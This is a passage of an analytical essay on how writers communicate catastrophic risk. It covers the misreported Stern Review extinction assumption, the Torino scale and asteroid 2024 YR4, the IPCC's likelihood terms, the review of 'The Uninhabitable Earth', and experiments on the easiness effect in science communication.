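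Giving readers only the result for a middle estimate of the smoke can also hide the possibility that the same war could affect the climate far less, or far more. In the 1980s the National Academy of Sciences estimated that a major nuclear war would produce 180 million metric tons of smoke, with a range of 20 million to 650 million. In an early Livermore model that Levi and Rothman describe, 150 million tons released in July cooled the land beneath the smoke by as much as 30°C to 35°C, while a tenth of that amount had very little effect.

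A writer can still lead with a moderate scenario, since most articles have room to describe only one in detail. She then needs to say briefly why she chose it and what the milder and more severe cases would look like. If she leaves out the severe case only because it might make readers give up, she withholds information they need to judge the risk for themselves.

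## Putting a number on a rare disaster: an extinction estimate, an asteroid scale and the IPCC's wording

A probability gives readers information that a frightening scenario cannot, but only if it is based on evidence. In 2016 the press reported a probability of human extinction that was originally an assumption in an economic model. Astronomers calculate the chance of an asteroid impact from telescope observations, while climate scientists often replace numbers with words such as "very likely", each defined as a range of probabilities.

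### How an assumption became a headline

The extinction figure comes from the *Stern Review on the Economics of Climate Change*, which the economist Nicholas Stern wrote for the British government in 2006. Economists who compare the cost of cutting emissions now with the harm avoided later usually discount the future, which means they give benefits less weight the later they arrive. Stern thought it wrong to give people's welfare less weight merely because they would be born later. But he accepted that they might never be born, so he assumed a 0.1% chance each year that humanity would die out. At that rate, the welfare of someone living a century from now counts for about 90% as much as that of someone alive today, compared with 22% at a rate of 1.5% a year.

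The assumption was useful in the model, but it is strange as a forecast, because applying it every year gives humanity less than one chance in 20,000 of surviving another 10,000 years.

Ten years later, Cotton-Barratt, Farquhar and colleagues (2016) used the number in *Global Catastrophic Risks 2016*, a report by two Oxford groups, the Global Priorities Project and the Future of Humanity Institute. Robinson Meyer then wrote about it for The Atlantic in *Human Extinction Isn't That Unlikely* (2016). Others repeated the claim, including Geier (2016) in Fortune's *Don't Worry About Car Crashes, You're Just Going to Die in an Extinction Event*, HughPickens.com, a user of the technology site Slashdot, in *Global Catastrophe, Even Human Extinction, Isn't All That Unlikely*, and a columnist in The Irish Times' *Apocalypse soon?* (2016). The risk communication consultant Peter Sandman traced the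 early steps in this chain in *Car Crashes and Mass Extinction Events* (2016).

| Where the number appeared | What it had become |
|---|---|
| Stern Review | An assumption for weighing future welfare |
| *Global Catastrophic Risks 2016*, main text | A chance that the Stern Review "suggested" |
| The same report, full-page quotation | An "estimate" that, if correct, makes extinction over five times likelier than a car crash to kill a typical person |
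| The Atlantic, subtitle | The same comparison, without the "if" |
| Fortune | Something the Stern Review "believe" |
| Slashdot | The chance of extinction from climate change or accidental nuclear war |
| The Irish Times | Part of a "sobering calculation" by the report's authors |

At an extinction risk of 0.1% a year, the chance of surviving a century is 0.999 to the power of 100, or about 90.5%, which leaves a 9.5% chance of extinction. Meyer put an American's annual risk of dying in a car crash at 1 in 9,395, or about 1.1% over a century. Extinction therefore appears about nine times as likely, so "more than five times" was cautious.

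Some of the retellings contained arithmetic errors. Geier converted Meyer's lifetime crash risk of 1 in 120 into 1.2%, when it is about 0.8%. *Atrocious Math Mars Atlantic "Mass Extinction" Article* (2016) objects that the comparison mixed time frames by setting a century of extinction risk against a lifetime of car travel. The objection is fair, but using the same time frame changes the comparison very little. A lifetime risk of 1 in 120 implies a life of about 78 years. The assumed extinction risk over that period is 7.5%, still about nine times the crash risk.

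The comparison still depends on Stern's assumption of 0.1%, even with the time periods corrected. If Stern had assumed 0.01%, the same correct arithmetic would have made extinction about as likely as death in a car crash.

Meyer's article contained better evidence for a less extreme claim. He reported that two events in the past two millennia, the plagues of the sixth and fourteenth centuries, are known to have killed more than a tenth of humanity. That rate is also 0.1% a year, but for a catastrophe that most people survive. If such a catastrophe killed 15% of the population, an average person's risk of dying in one would be about 0.015% a year, or 1.4 times the American risk of dying in a car crash. Two plagues from before modern medicine are a poor basis for predicting this century, but readers can at least see the evidence behind the number and decide how far to trust it.

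### Correction and defense

A critic on the blogging site Tumblr provided the first effective check after publication, pointing out that Stern had never offered 0.1% as an empirical estimate. The Global Priorities Project accepted the main point, published a list of errata that linked to the critique, and persuaded The Atlantic to revise its article. Sandman noticed that the magazine's correction note introduced another mistake by describing the assumption as a ".01 chance" of extinction per year, which is 1% rather than 0.1%.

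The correction attracted less attention than the claim. The journalist Faye Flam wrote a story about the episode for Bloomberg News, but on May 17 the editors decided not to run it because they thought readers had lost interest in the original article. Fortune's version still had no correction in April 2026. In *The end is nigh!*, Cook (2016) reported the correction to readers of a bioethics newsletter and added that the mistake did not inspire much confidence in the field.

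Sandman partly defended the report. Its wider argument, which does not depend on the 0.1% figure, was that people should prepare for unlikely catastrophes just as they wear seat belts even though a crash on any one trip is unlikely. He also noted that the report covered any event that killed a tenth of humanity, which must be at least as likely as one that killed everyone. That is correct, but 0.1% would be a minimum for the chance of such an event only if it were a real estimate of the chance of extinction.

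According to Sandman, people often mistake modeling assumptions for estimates. In 2004 an economist at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention entered assumptions about a fairly mild influenza pandemic into a computer program, which calculated 2 million to 7.4 million deaths. The media widely reported this as the agency's prediction.

### The Torino scale

Astronomers who find an asteroid that might hit the Earth have much more to work with, because they can measure its position and calculate its orbit. Richard Binzel, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), created the Torino scale to explain the results to the public, and a working group of the International Astronomical Union adopted it in 1999. It combines the chance of a collision with the damage one would do. *The Torino Impact Hazard Scale* gives the levels in their current form:

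| Level | Zone | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | White, no hazard | Almost no chance of collision, or an object too small to do much damage |
| 1 | Green, normal | Collision extremely unlikely; no cause for public concern |
| 2 to 4 | Yellow, meriting attention by astronomers | Level 2: collision very unlikely. Levels 3 and 4: at least a 1% chance of local (3) or regional (4) destruction |
| 5 to 7 | Orange, threatening | A serious but uncertain threat of regional devastation (5) or global catastrophe (6 and 7) |
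| 8 to 10 | Red, certain collision | Local (8), regional (9) or global (10) damage |

Astronomers originally called the yellow zone, levels 2 to 4, "meriting concern". Critics complained that this frightened people, which Binzel called "the opposite of what was intended". Repeated false alarms also damaged the astronomers' reputation. NASA's Donald Yeomans said in Astronomy's *Impact risk scale revised* that the public sees that "NASA predicts an impact, and then the next day withdraws" it.

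The new wording, announced in April 2005, replaced "concern" with "attention by astronomers" and added that further observations would most likely return an object to level 0. The calculations stayed the same. MIT News' *Revised asteroid scale aids understanding of impact risk* reports that the revision took nearly a year of consultation with astronomers worldwide. The article mentions no test on lay readers, whom the old wording had frightened.

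In December 2004, astronomers briefly estimated a 2.7% chance that the asteroid Apophis would hit the Earth in 2029. They rated it level 4 on the Torino scale, still the highest rating any object has received. They then found Apophis in images taken three months before its discovery, which allowed them to rule out the 2029 impact.

### Asteroid 2024 YR4

The next serious alert came 20 years later. A telescope in Chile found the asteroid 2024 YR4 on December 27, 2024, and three monitoring centers soon calculated that it might hit Earth on December 22, 2032. The asteroid was 40 to 90 meters wide, large enough to devastate a city but far too small to cause a global catastrophe.

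In *Astrometric follow-up of near-Earth asteroid 2024 YR4 during a Torino scale level 3 alert* (2026), Micheli, Devogèle and colleagues describe how astronomers tracked the asteroid. *2024 YR4* (2026) dates the asteroid's rise to level 3 to January 27. The later figures come from NASA's *Latest Calculations Conclude Asteroid 2024 YR4 Now Poses No Significant Threat to Earth* (2025) and the European Space Agency's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 no longer poses significant impact risk* (2025).

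| Date in 2025 | Chance of hitting the Earth in 2032 |
|---|---|
| January 27 | Above 1%; Torino level 3 |
| February 18 | 3.1% (NASA), 2.8% (ESA) |
| February 19 | 1.5% (NASA) |
| February 20 | 0.28% (NASA) |
| February 25 | 0.001% (ESA); Torino level 0 |

On January 29 the International Asteroid Warning Network issued its first official notification of a potential impact. In mid-February the full moon stopped observations for about a week. Large telescopes found the asteroid again in the second half of the month, and their measurements ended the alert.

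The probability rose because the measurements were improving. At first, astronomers can predict only a long region in which an asteroid will be years later. Suppose, for simplicity, that this region is a line 1 million kilometers long, that the asteroid is equally likely to be anywhere on it, and that the Earth lies across part of it. The Earth is about 12,750 kilometers wide, so the chance of impact is 1.3%. If new observations shorten the line to 400,000 kilometers and the Earth still lies across it, the chance rises to 3.2%. If later observations shorten the line so that it no longer crosses the Earth, the chance drops to zero.

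ESA (2025) gave this explanation in words on the day of the peak, when it announced that 2024 YR4 had passed Apophis's record. It wrote that the rise was "an expected result" because the Earth filled a larger fraction of the shrinking region. In The Planetary Society's *Should you be worried about Asteroid 2024 YR4?* (2025), chief scientist Bruce Betts also told readers that the odds often go up before they drop to zero.

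The explanation is correct but less reassuring than it sounds, because the probability would also have risen if the asteroid had been heading for the Earth, and would then have kept rising to 100%. At 3.1%, astronomers should expect about one in 32 such alerts to end in an impact. Readers who learn only that a rise is normal might ignore a rise that precedes an impact. When the figure was 2.3%, NASA avoided this problem by saying that later observations might rule out an impact but that the probability might also continue to rise.

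The asteroid 2024 YR4 stayed at level 3 on the Torino scale while its probability of impact rose above 3% and fell back to 1.5% (Live Science, *'Just the tip of the iceberg'*, 2025). A reader who saw only the level would have missed those changes, but none of them called for a different response.

A probability alone can also give a poor idea of the danger. Scientific American's *Notorious asteroid 2024 YR4 won't crash into the moon after all* (2026) describes the asteroid as having looked like "the most dangerous space rock ever discovered". 2024 YR4 had a slightly higher chance of impact than Apophis, but Apophis, which is about 375 meters wide, got a higher Torino rating because it could have devastated a region.

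The asteroid's chance of hitting the Moon followed the same pattern over a longer period. It rose from 0.8% in February 2025 to about 4% that spring, when the asteroid faded from view. The James Webb Space Telescope found it again in February 2026, and ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 will not impact the Moon* (2026) reports that it will pass more than 20,000 kilometers from the Moon.

### The IPCC's likelihood words

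The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, describes the likelihood of many of its findings in words with defined probability ranges. It prints the words in italics and lists the ranges separately, often in a footnote.

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
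| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The ranges let scientists report a finding without inventing a precise percentage. They overlap, so calling something with a 95% chance "likely" would be correct but uninformative. A separate confidence scale, from very low to very high, describes how good the evidence is and how much experts agree.

In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* (2009), the psychologist David Budescu and his colleagues Stephen Broomell and Han-Hui Por asked more than 200 volunteers what probabilities they thought sentences from the IPCC's 2007 report conveyed. The answers were generally closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, so volunteers read "very likely" as less probable than it was meant to be and "very unlikely" as more probable. Answers differed widely between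 readers and depended partly on their views about climate change. Showing people the IPCC's table of definitions did not solve the problem.

For *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* (2014), Budescu, Por, Broomell and Smithson tested how readers in 24 countries and 17 languages understood the IPCC's probability terms. When a sentence included the numbers, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)", readers' interpretations were closer to the official ranges than when it used words alone, and the differences between terms were clearer. The pattern was similar across languages, so misreading of the terms does not come from English alone.

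The numbers helped, but readers still made errors. Some answers may also have drifted toward 50% because participants who were unsure how to answer chose a number near the middle. Still, writers can add a few figures with little effort, and a reader who sees "greater than 90%" does not have to look for a footnote.

For catastrophic risks, the IPCC's terms are least informative at the bottom of the scale. "Exceptionally unlikely" covers both a chance of one in 200 and a chance of one in a billion, which call for very different precautions. The choice of term also depends on the period covered. Stern's assumed extinction risk would be "exceptionally unlikely" in any one year but only "very unlikely" over a century, so a reader who saw the two phrases in different articles might think the experts disagreed.

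### One scale for every catastrophe

In *Global Catastrophic and Existential Risks Communication Scale*, Turchin and Denkenberger (2017) proposed a scale for every kind of catastrophe, modeled on the Torino scale for asteroids. Its six colors mainly reflect the chance of human extinction over the next 100 years. White means less than 0.00001%, green runs from there to 0.001%, yellow from 0.001% to 0.1%, and orange from 0.1% to 10%. Red starts at 10%, and purple is for immediate danger. They rated asteroids green; supervolcanoes, natural pandemics and global warming yellow; nuclear war and synthetic biology orange; and AI red.

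Turchin and Denkenberger chose wide ranges because they thought precise figures would be meaningless. As an example of false precision, they cited a survey of experts that put the chance of extinction this century at 19%. They also argued that the right response seldom depends on the exact number, since an asteroid with a 5% chance of impact calls for nearly the same action as one with a 25% chance. This is a reasonable argument for rounding when experts roughly agree, but they acknowledged that expert estimates for AI sometimes range from "inevitable" to "impossible", which is too wide a range for a single color on their scale.

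The main objection is that most of the colors are not based on anything like the asteroid measurements. Turchin and Denkenberger wrote that for most catastrophic risks, especially those from technology, there are many conflicting opinions "but little hard data". *Extinction of the human species*, a review of research on the subject, similarly refers to "deep uncertainty". Torino ratings also apply to single objects whose orbits astronomers can check, and new observations lowered 2024 YR4 from level 3 to level 0 within a week of its peak. No comparable measurement could move AI from red to green, because the numbers for AI are personal estimates.

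Turchin and Denkenberger would let scientists agree on a color for a risk even when they do not know its probability, and choose a higher color if the risk is urgent or severe. In their more detailed chart, they give unaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals conflict with human ones, a 1% to 10% chance this century, which is below the range for red. A reader who saw this risk rated red and looked up the color in the list would conclude that the chance was at least 10%.

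Borrowing the Torino scale's colors could also easily lead people who know that scale to misread a red rating for AI, because red on the Torino scale means that an asteroid collision is certain.

Rough ratings can still help readers compare dangers they would otherwise know only from films or headlines. Turchin and Denkenberger rightly observe that the usual alternative is a vague claim about probability. A writer who uses such a rating could treat the quality of the evidence separately, as the IPCC does, and say beside each color whether the rating comes from counts of past events, a model or expert opinion.

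## "The Uninhabitable Earth", 2017: scientists review a worst-case article

A writer who distrusts the available probabilities can leave them out, as the journalist David Wallace-Wells did in a New York magazine cover story. *The Uninhabitable Earth* (Wallace-Wells, 2017), published on July 9, described what global warming might do if people made little effort to cut emissions: deadly heat, famine, disease, foul air, war, economic collapse and poisoned oceans. Some earlier drafts included estimates of likelihood, but he told The Washington Post that he considered such numbers "quite speculative" (the report also ran in ArcticToday as *Scientists challenge magazine story about 'uninhabitable Earth'*).

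He gave readers two different accounts of the article's purpose. In a passage quoted in Sierra Club's *Fear Factor*, a defense of the article, he wrote that it was "not a series of predictions" but a portrait of where the planet was heading "absent aggressive action". Yet he also called the worst-case scenarios "our schedule".

The scenarios assumed warming of 4, 6 and 8°C. The IPCC had given a likely range of 2.6°C to 4.8°C by the end of the century for its highest-emission scenario. Wallace-Wells told the Post that about 2.5°C or 3°C seemed most likely. Including that estimate would have taken one sentence in the 7,300-word article.

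The Post also found that Wallace-Wells didn't make clear whether he meant Celsius or Fahrenheit when he wrote that at "seven degrees of warming" people in much of the tropics would be unable to cool down. The study he seems to have used considered 7°C. An American who assumed Fahrenheit would have pictured a rise of 3.9°C, which is within the IPCC's likely range for the highest emissions, while 7°C is far above it.

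New York magazine's print editor told the Sierra Club that more than 2.5 million people read the article within about a week. RealClearBooks' *A Picture of the World After Climate Change* (2019) reports that it was the magazine's most widely read story until an excerpt from a book about the Trump White House overtook it in 2018.

### How Climate Feedback reviewed it

Climate Feedback is a network of scientists who assess widely read climate articles. Its reviewers have doctorates and recent papers in leading journals, according to Climate Feedback's *A global network of scientists fact-checking climate change news*. They use a web tool to attach comments to particular sentences. Climate Feedback's parent organization, Science Feedback, told the International Fact-Checking Network (IFCN, 2018) that reviewers may comment only on claims related to their expertise.

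Each reviewer also rates the whole article from +2 (very high credibility) to −2 (very low), and the article's score is the average of these ratings. Science Feedback's *Process* defines 0 as no significant errors but too little insight to inform the reader, and −1 as significant inaccuracies or misleading statements. If reviewers largely disagree, the editors give no score.

Reviewers are supposed to reach their ratings independently, and the editors publish all the comments together. But one reviewer of this article wrote that he agreed with a colleague's "comment above", so at least some of them could see one another's annotations and were not working fully independently.

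Science Feedback's *Scientists explain what New York Magazine article on "The Uninhabitable Earth" gets wrong* (2017) gave the article a score of −0.7. Climate Feedback (2017) described this as "low" credibility and reported that most reviewers had tagged the article "Alarmist", "Imprecise/Unclear" and "Misleading".

News accounts differ on how many scientists took part. The Independent's *Climate change doomsday warning of 'rolling death smog' and 'perpetual war' criticised by scientists* gave 14, Physics Today's *Climate catastrophe article meets red team–blue team stunt* (2017) gave 16, and the Sierra Club gave 17. Climate Feedback added several comments just after it published the review, which probably explains the early count of 14. The final version has comments from 16 reviewers and from the climatologist Michael Mann, whom Science Feedback's *Michael Mann* lists as a guest analyst,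 so the count of 17 presumably includes him.

### False statements, missing context and missing likelihood

The comments on single sentences are more useful than the score of −0.7 for learning what was wrong with the article, because a reviewer could choose −1 for false statements or for true ones that mislead. Alexis Berg, a climate researcher at Harvard, commented on an example of each main kind of fault.

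| Fault | Claim in the article | Berg's objection |
|---|---|---|
| False statement | Temperature can shift by ten degrees or more in a decade | Ice cores show such swings in Greenland, not across the planet |
| Missing context | The Amazon provides 20% of our oxygen | Forests consume as much oxygen as they produce, so clearing the Amazon would not remove a fifth of the supply |
| Missing likelihood | What heat waves would do at two, four and six degrees of warming | Readers also need to know how probable each level is |

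The title is false if taken literally. Daniel Swain, a climate scientist in Los Angeles, wrote that no plausible scenario would make the Earth truly uninhabitable. In the text, Wallace-Wells claimed more narrowly that "parts of the Earth" would likely become close to uninhabitable, and The Independent reported that he did not believe the whole planet would be uninhabitable by 2100. People who saw only the headline on social media read a claim that Wallace-Wells himself rejected, at least for this century.

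The sentence about satellites was harder to classify. Wallace-Wells wrote that, according to new satellite data, the planet had warmed since 1998 "more than twice as fast as scientists had thought". Mann called this "just not true". Carl Mears of Remote Sensing Systems, the group that produced the data, said it was true of the group's own record but "somewhat misleading". The group's corrected record showed about 2.6 times as much warming from 1998 to 2016 as the old one.

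Mears explained that the ratio was so large partly because the comparison began in 1998. A strong El Niño, a natural warming of the Pacific, made that year unusually hot, so any trend that begins there looks small. Starting in 1999 lowers the ratio to 1.6. To illustrate with invented figures, adding a correction of 0.08°C per decade to a trend of 0.05°C multiplies the trend by 2.6, but adding it to a trend of 0.13°C multiplies the trend by only 1.6.

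Scientists also had other records, which Wallace-Wells did not mention. For years, weather balloons had shown more warming than most satellite records, and the correction brought one low record closer to the rest. Victor Venema of the University of Bonn thought the correction was good news, if anything, because it reduced uncertainty. A fact-checker who looked up "more than twice" in the group's data would have found it correct and might have approved the sentence.

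The main fault in the methane passage was that it didn't say how likely the release was. Wallace-Wells described all the carbon in the Arctic's frozen ground as "scheduled to be released", partly as methane, which he said multiplied the carbon's warming power 86 times. The Post cited a large 2015 study that projected only 5% to 15% of this carbon would escape this century, mostly as carbon dioxide.

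The figure of 86 was also the wrong one for this comparison. It applies to equal masses of methane and carbon dioxide, but the question was how much it matters whether a carbon atom escapes as methane or as carbon dioxide. A molecule of either gas contains one carbon atom, but a carbon dioxide molecule weighs 2.75 times as much as a methane molecule. Charles Koven of Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory therefore divided 86 by 2.75 to get about 31.

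Koven left open the possibility of more serious effects from thawing ground. But a climate scientist writing for the blog RealClimate (2019) ruled out an imminent methane release large enough to seriously affect the global climate. He pointed out that there isn't enough methane and that the Arctic has been warmer before without such a release.

Wallace-Wells reported that most of the scientists he had spoken with assumed "we'll lose" Miami and Bangladesh within the century. Richard Betts of Britain's Met Office agreed that coastal floods would become more frequent, but replied that much of Bangladesh faces no permanent flooding this century. Bangladeshi researchers and officials are also planning how to adapt, citing the Netherlands as an example. Wallace-Wells did not specify how much of the country would be lost, or what he assumed people would do to protect it. Another reviewer, Benjamin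 Horton, found that peer-reviewed research supported the article's figures of at least four feet of sea-level rise and possibly ten, so the exaggeration was in concluding that this rise would mean losing the whole country.

Longreads counted seven uses of "may" and six of "suggest" in the article, and thought many readers had overlooked these cautious words. However, neither word indicates how likely an outcome is.

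Some mistakes were outside climate physics. *The perils of maximal climate dystopia* (Crowder, 2017), in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, objected to a passage about bubonic plague emerging from melting ice. The disease already occurs in the southwestern United States, and antibiotics can treat it.

### The dispute over worst cases

Climate Feedback's editors wrote that the review addressed only accuracy, not the decision to focus on worst cases. Some reviewers commented on that decision anyway, and not all of them objected to it. David Archer of the University of Chicago found inaccurate statements and unsupported conclusions, but did not consider the article's overall thrust "wrong, wildly misleading, or out of bounds". Venema welcomed the article's attention to unlikely outcomes because they make up a large part of the total risk, although he thought its errors tended to exaggerate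 that risk.

Swain criticized the article for omitting likelihoods but supported one of its premises, that a future worse than expected is more likely than one better than expected. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose the chance of 2°C of warming is 20%, of 3°C 40%, of 4°C 25% and of 5°C 15%. The most likely outcome is 3°C, but the chance of more warming than that is 40%, twice the chance of less.

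The Sierra Club quoted Swain and then restated his point "more plainly", saying that a climate disaster is more likely than people avoiding the worst effects of climate change. That doesn't follow, because in the example bad surprises are more likely than good ones, but people still have an 85% chance of avoiding the worst outcome.

Wallace-Wells defended his choice of scenarios by saying that people treat the middle projection as the worst case and so ignore half of the possible outcomes. This is a good reason to write about warming above the middle projection, but it doesn't justify citing 8°C without saying how likely it is, because most outcomes in that upper half are much milder. Mann, his best-known critic, agreed in an interview with him that governments should take improbable catastrophes into account, so the two men disagreed more about how to present worst cases than about whether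 they matter.

They also disagreed about what readers already believed. In his introduction to the annotated edition, Wallace-Wells (2017) argued that many more people were too complacent than too frightened. But Physics Today reported that Oren Cass, a conservative policy writer, had cited a finding that 39% of Americans thought global warming had at least an even chance of making humans extinct. Cass published this two days after the article appeared, so the article can hardly have caused that belief. Some people can underestimate a danger while others greatly overestimate it, and an article that gives no probabilities doesn't correct either group.

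Mann argued that fear does not motivate people. The Sierra Club replied that frightening campaigns against drunk driving had worked when they told people how to protect themselves. The 63-country climate experiment does not fully support either position, because its negative-emotion text increased sharing but appeared to reduce effort on the tree-planting task.

The RealClimate essay expressed skepticism about any attempt to adjust the science for its effect on the public, because nobody knows for certain what that effect will be. Its author thought that dismissing plausible worst cases made them more likely and that dwelling on impossible ones wasted attention. By that standard, Wallace-Wells was right to write about extreme heat, which Berg called an underappreciated danger, but should have told readers how much warming would produce such heat and how likely that much warming was.

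### What the review changed

New York published its annotated edition within a week. The notes gave sources for the article's claims. Robert Kopp of Rutgers University had complained that the claims were hard to check without sources. Wallace-Wells wrote that the magazine had made four "minor" corrections and adjustments. One concerned the climatologist James Hansen. According to the Sierra Club, he had objected to a statement that he no longer supported a carbon tax.

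The satellite sentence now referred to news stories that "seemed to suggest" faster warming, and added that the underlying story was "considerably less alarming than the headlines". The magazine also changed the ten-degree shift in a decade to five degrees Celsius within thirteen years. Science Feedback's list of changes does not include the title or the sentences about methane and Bangladesh. The magazine had mostly fixed claims that were wrong as written and left those that needed context or a statement of how likely they were. Fixing those too would have changed the tone of the article, which Wallace-Wells was still defending.

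He expanded the article into a book in 2019 and kept the title. The article opened with "It is, I promise, worse than you think." According to WPR, the book began, "It is worse, much worse, than you think." Andy Fitch, who interviewed him about the book, observed that its first page did not dwell on conditional phrases such as "Barring a change of course on fossil fuels".

Climate Feedback had more success with an article in The Telegraph that wrongly warned of an impending ice age. The newspaper issued a public correction and substantially changed the online text, according to the climate blog Variable Variability (2016). Because the article's central claim was false, correcting it undermined the whole story.

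People can also use criticism made after publication for their own purposes. One reviewer, Pierre Friedlingstein, warned that an article so easy to prove wrong would let people imply that the whole problem of climate change was exaggerated. Cass had already quoted Mann's criticism in an attack on climate journalism.

The annotated edition could help the article's first readers only if they returned to it. Research on political misinformation suggests that corrections have limited reach and that their effects may not last. *Correcting campaign misinformation*, an experiment during Britain's 2017 general election, surveyed people twice and found that a fact-check reduced belief in a false claim only in the short term. *Outlet- and Topic-Level Selective Avoidance*, by Lavigne, Fogarty and colleagues, combined surveys with data on people's online behavior. It found that most supporters of Donald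 Trump encountered little content of any kind about election fraud around the 2020 and 2022 elections, which means that few corrections could have reached them.

People who finished a long article about climate change were probably more interested in its subject than the average voter is in fact-checks. But they had little reason to reread it, so they were unlikely to see the corrections, which the magazine listed in the annotations and at the end of the original article.

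## Experiments on what easy science texts do to readers

Few readers of a popular article see a correction, so it matters how readily they believe the first version and whether they think to check it. In 2012 Lisa Scharrer and Rainer Bromme, psychologists at the University of Münster, published their first experiments on the easiness effect, the tendency of lay readers to trust science more when it is easy to understand. Later experiments, several of them much larger, have confirmed parts of the effect and failed to find others.

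### From invented claims to real articles

Scharrer, Bromme and colleagues (2012), in *The seduction of easiness*, gave lay people short texts that argued for scientific claims, such as medical ones. Each text had one version full of technical terms and another that put those terms into everyday words. The claims were made up so that readers would know as little as possible about them beforehand. People who read the easy version agreed more with the claim, trusted their own judgment of it more and felt less need to consult an expert.

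Most later studies use some form of these three measures, and many add a rating of how credible the text or its author seems. *Information Easiness Affects Non-experts’ Evaluation of Scientific Claims* (Scharrer, Bromme and Stadtler, 2021) describes the effects in this early work as medium to large.

Scharrer and three colleagues used published health articles in *When science becomes too easy* (2017) because readers might treat a text written for an experiment differently from one in a newspaper. Fradera (2017) describes the procedure in *Accessible science reporting can foster overconfidence in readers*. The 73 German participants had an average age of 34 and varied educational backgrounds. They imagined that a friend with a health problem had asked whether a claim was true, such as whether eating chillies lowers blood pressure, and then read an article on the question. Each person read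 two articles from popular outlets, such as the tabloid *Bild*, and two from outlets for experts. The researchers reproduced the articles word for word but hid their sources.

Both kinds of article made readers more likely to accept the claim, but the popular ones had a larger effect. The popular articles also left readers more confident in their own judgment and less eager for advice from someone who knew more, although readers admitted they were not completely sure. Chemistry World described the effect as moderate.

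Readers did not rate the popular articles as more credible. Potions for Muggles' *Who comes up with journal acronyms?* (2017) quotes the researchers' suggestion that lay people distinguish between what is credible "in terms of official science" and "what they personally accept as true". A survey of credibility alone would therefore have missed the effect.

Using real articles also made the cause harder to identify. The expert articles kept technical detail that the popular ones left out, so readers may have responded to the missing detail as well as to the familiar words. The 2012 experiments are better evidence of the effect of vocabulary alone.

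### Why an easy text might persuade

Researchers have proposed two explanations. The first is that readers mistake an easy text for an easy subject. Someone who quickly understands that soot blocks sunlight may conclude that predicting a nuclear winter is simple too, and that she can judge the prediction herself.

In *You'd Better Ask an Expert* (2014), Scharrer, Stadtler and Bromme tested whether they could correct this mistake. Students read easy or difficult health texts that described knowledge of the topic as complex, as uncomplicated, or did neither. Easy texts still made students rely more on their own decisions, but the increase was smaller among those who thought the topic was complex.

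The other explanation is fluency, the psychologists' term for how easy a mental task feels. They have found that people are more inclined to judge a statement true when they can process it easily. The words seem familiar, and readers take that familiarity as a sign that the claim is right. This could happen even to readers who know the subject is difficult, so telling them it is complex might not be enough.

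### Animated summaries

To reach the public, researchers increasingly publish plain language summaries, which are short, non-technical accounts of studies. Cochrane, which reviews medical evidence, has guidelines on the summaries' length, use of statistics and reporting of evidence quality. But Jonas, Kerwer and colleagues note in *Equivalent user experience and improved community augmented meta-analyses knowledge* that guidelines for writing these summaries are seldom based on empirical studies.

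In *A new dimension of simplified science communication* (2025), Salzmann, Walther and Kaspar tested plain language summaries as animated videos. They made two videos, each about two minutes long, for each of four published studies in social and political psychology, on subjects such as trust in politicians and language in a xenophobic online forum. In one video, a narrator read the plain language summary over simple cartoons, and in the other, the scientific abstract over more complex images.

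The participants were 179 students at German-language universities who did not study psychology. They saw either the four plain videos or the four scientific ones, and about 43% of them first watched a video that warned about the easiness effect. This two-by-two design created four groups. After each summary, participants rated several statements from 1 to 7.

| Rating | Plain summary | Scientific abstract | Difference in standard deviations |
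|---|---|---|---|
| The summary is comprehensible | 5.68 | 5.13 | 0.7 |
| The summary is trustworthy | 5.16 | 4.56 | 0.6 |
| I can judge whether the study is sound | 3.52 | 3.11 | 0.3 |
| I can decide without further information | 3.14 | 2.92 | 0.2; not significant |
| I would look for more information | 4.18 | 4.02 | 0.1; not significant |
| I would like, share or comment | 2.78 | 2.64 | 0.1; not significant |

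A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary. By convention, a difference of 0.2 standard deviations is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. The plain videos therefore had a medium effect on trust and a smaller one on confidence.

The average confidence ratings are all below 4, the middle of the scale. Even people who saw the plain videos tended to doubt that they could judge the study, though less than the others did. They were just as willing as the others to read comments, watch another video or get the full paper. In the earlier experiment that Salzmann and colleagues used as their model, readers of plain written summaries were more interested in the full paper than readers of the abstracts. Neither result suggests that an easy summary makes people stop looking for information.

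All the ratings were self-assessments, so people who saw the plain videos may have been overconfident, or they may have understood more and been right to feel confident. To find out, researchers would have to test whether the extra confidence came with better judgment.

### Warnings against overconfidence

The warning video, four and a half minutes long, explained the easiness effect, its causes and its dangers, and suggested ways to resist it. People who had watched it rated the summaries' trustworthiness at 4.75 on average, compared with 4.90 among those who hadn't. Their confidence in judging the studies averaged 3.26, compared with 3.33, and their readiness to decide without more information averaged 2.99, compared with 3.03. None of these differences was significant, and the researchers found no evidence that the warning worked better for people who then saw plain summaries.

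Salzmann and colleagues modeled the video on videos that had reduced other errors of judgment, but several of those lasted half an hour or more and used examples from everyday life. Participants also watched at home and may not have paid attention. Each group had only 35 to 56 people, so a small benefit could easily have gone undetected.

Other warnings have changed readers' judgments without removing the advantage of easy texts. In *Watch Out*, by Scharrer, Paper and Stadtler, 41 people without medical training read fictitious health claims, some labeled as disputed by independent fact-checkers. The labels made readers more skeptical of both easy and difficult texts, but the easy ones remained more persuasive. Such warnings can still be useful because fewer people believe the false claim, even if the gap between the two versions stays the same. In a 2019 experiment by Scharrer's group, readers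 favored easy texts even when the source was obviously not credible.

For catastrophic risks, the most relevant warning is that experts disagree, but accounts of how well this warning works are inconsistent. *Easy to Understand but Difficult to Decide* (Bromme, Britt and colleagues, 2013) compared texts about controversial and uncontroversial claims. According to a published summary, controversy did not weaken the effect of easy wording on how much readers relied on themselves. However, Salzmann and colleagues report that controversy partly reduced the effect on agreement and on readers' trust in their own decisions, but not the effect on credibility or on the wish to consult an expert.

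In a passage quoted in Times Higher Education's *Public more likely to ignore experts if science is too easy* (2016), Scharrer's team also recommends that science education make students aware that reliable judgments often require "deference to scientific experts".

### Larger studies, mixed results

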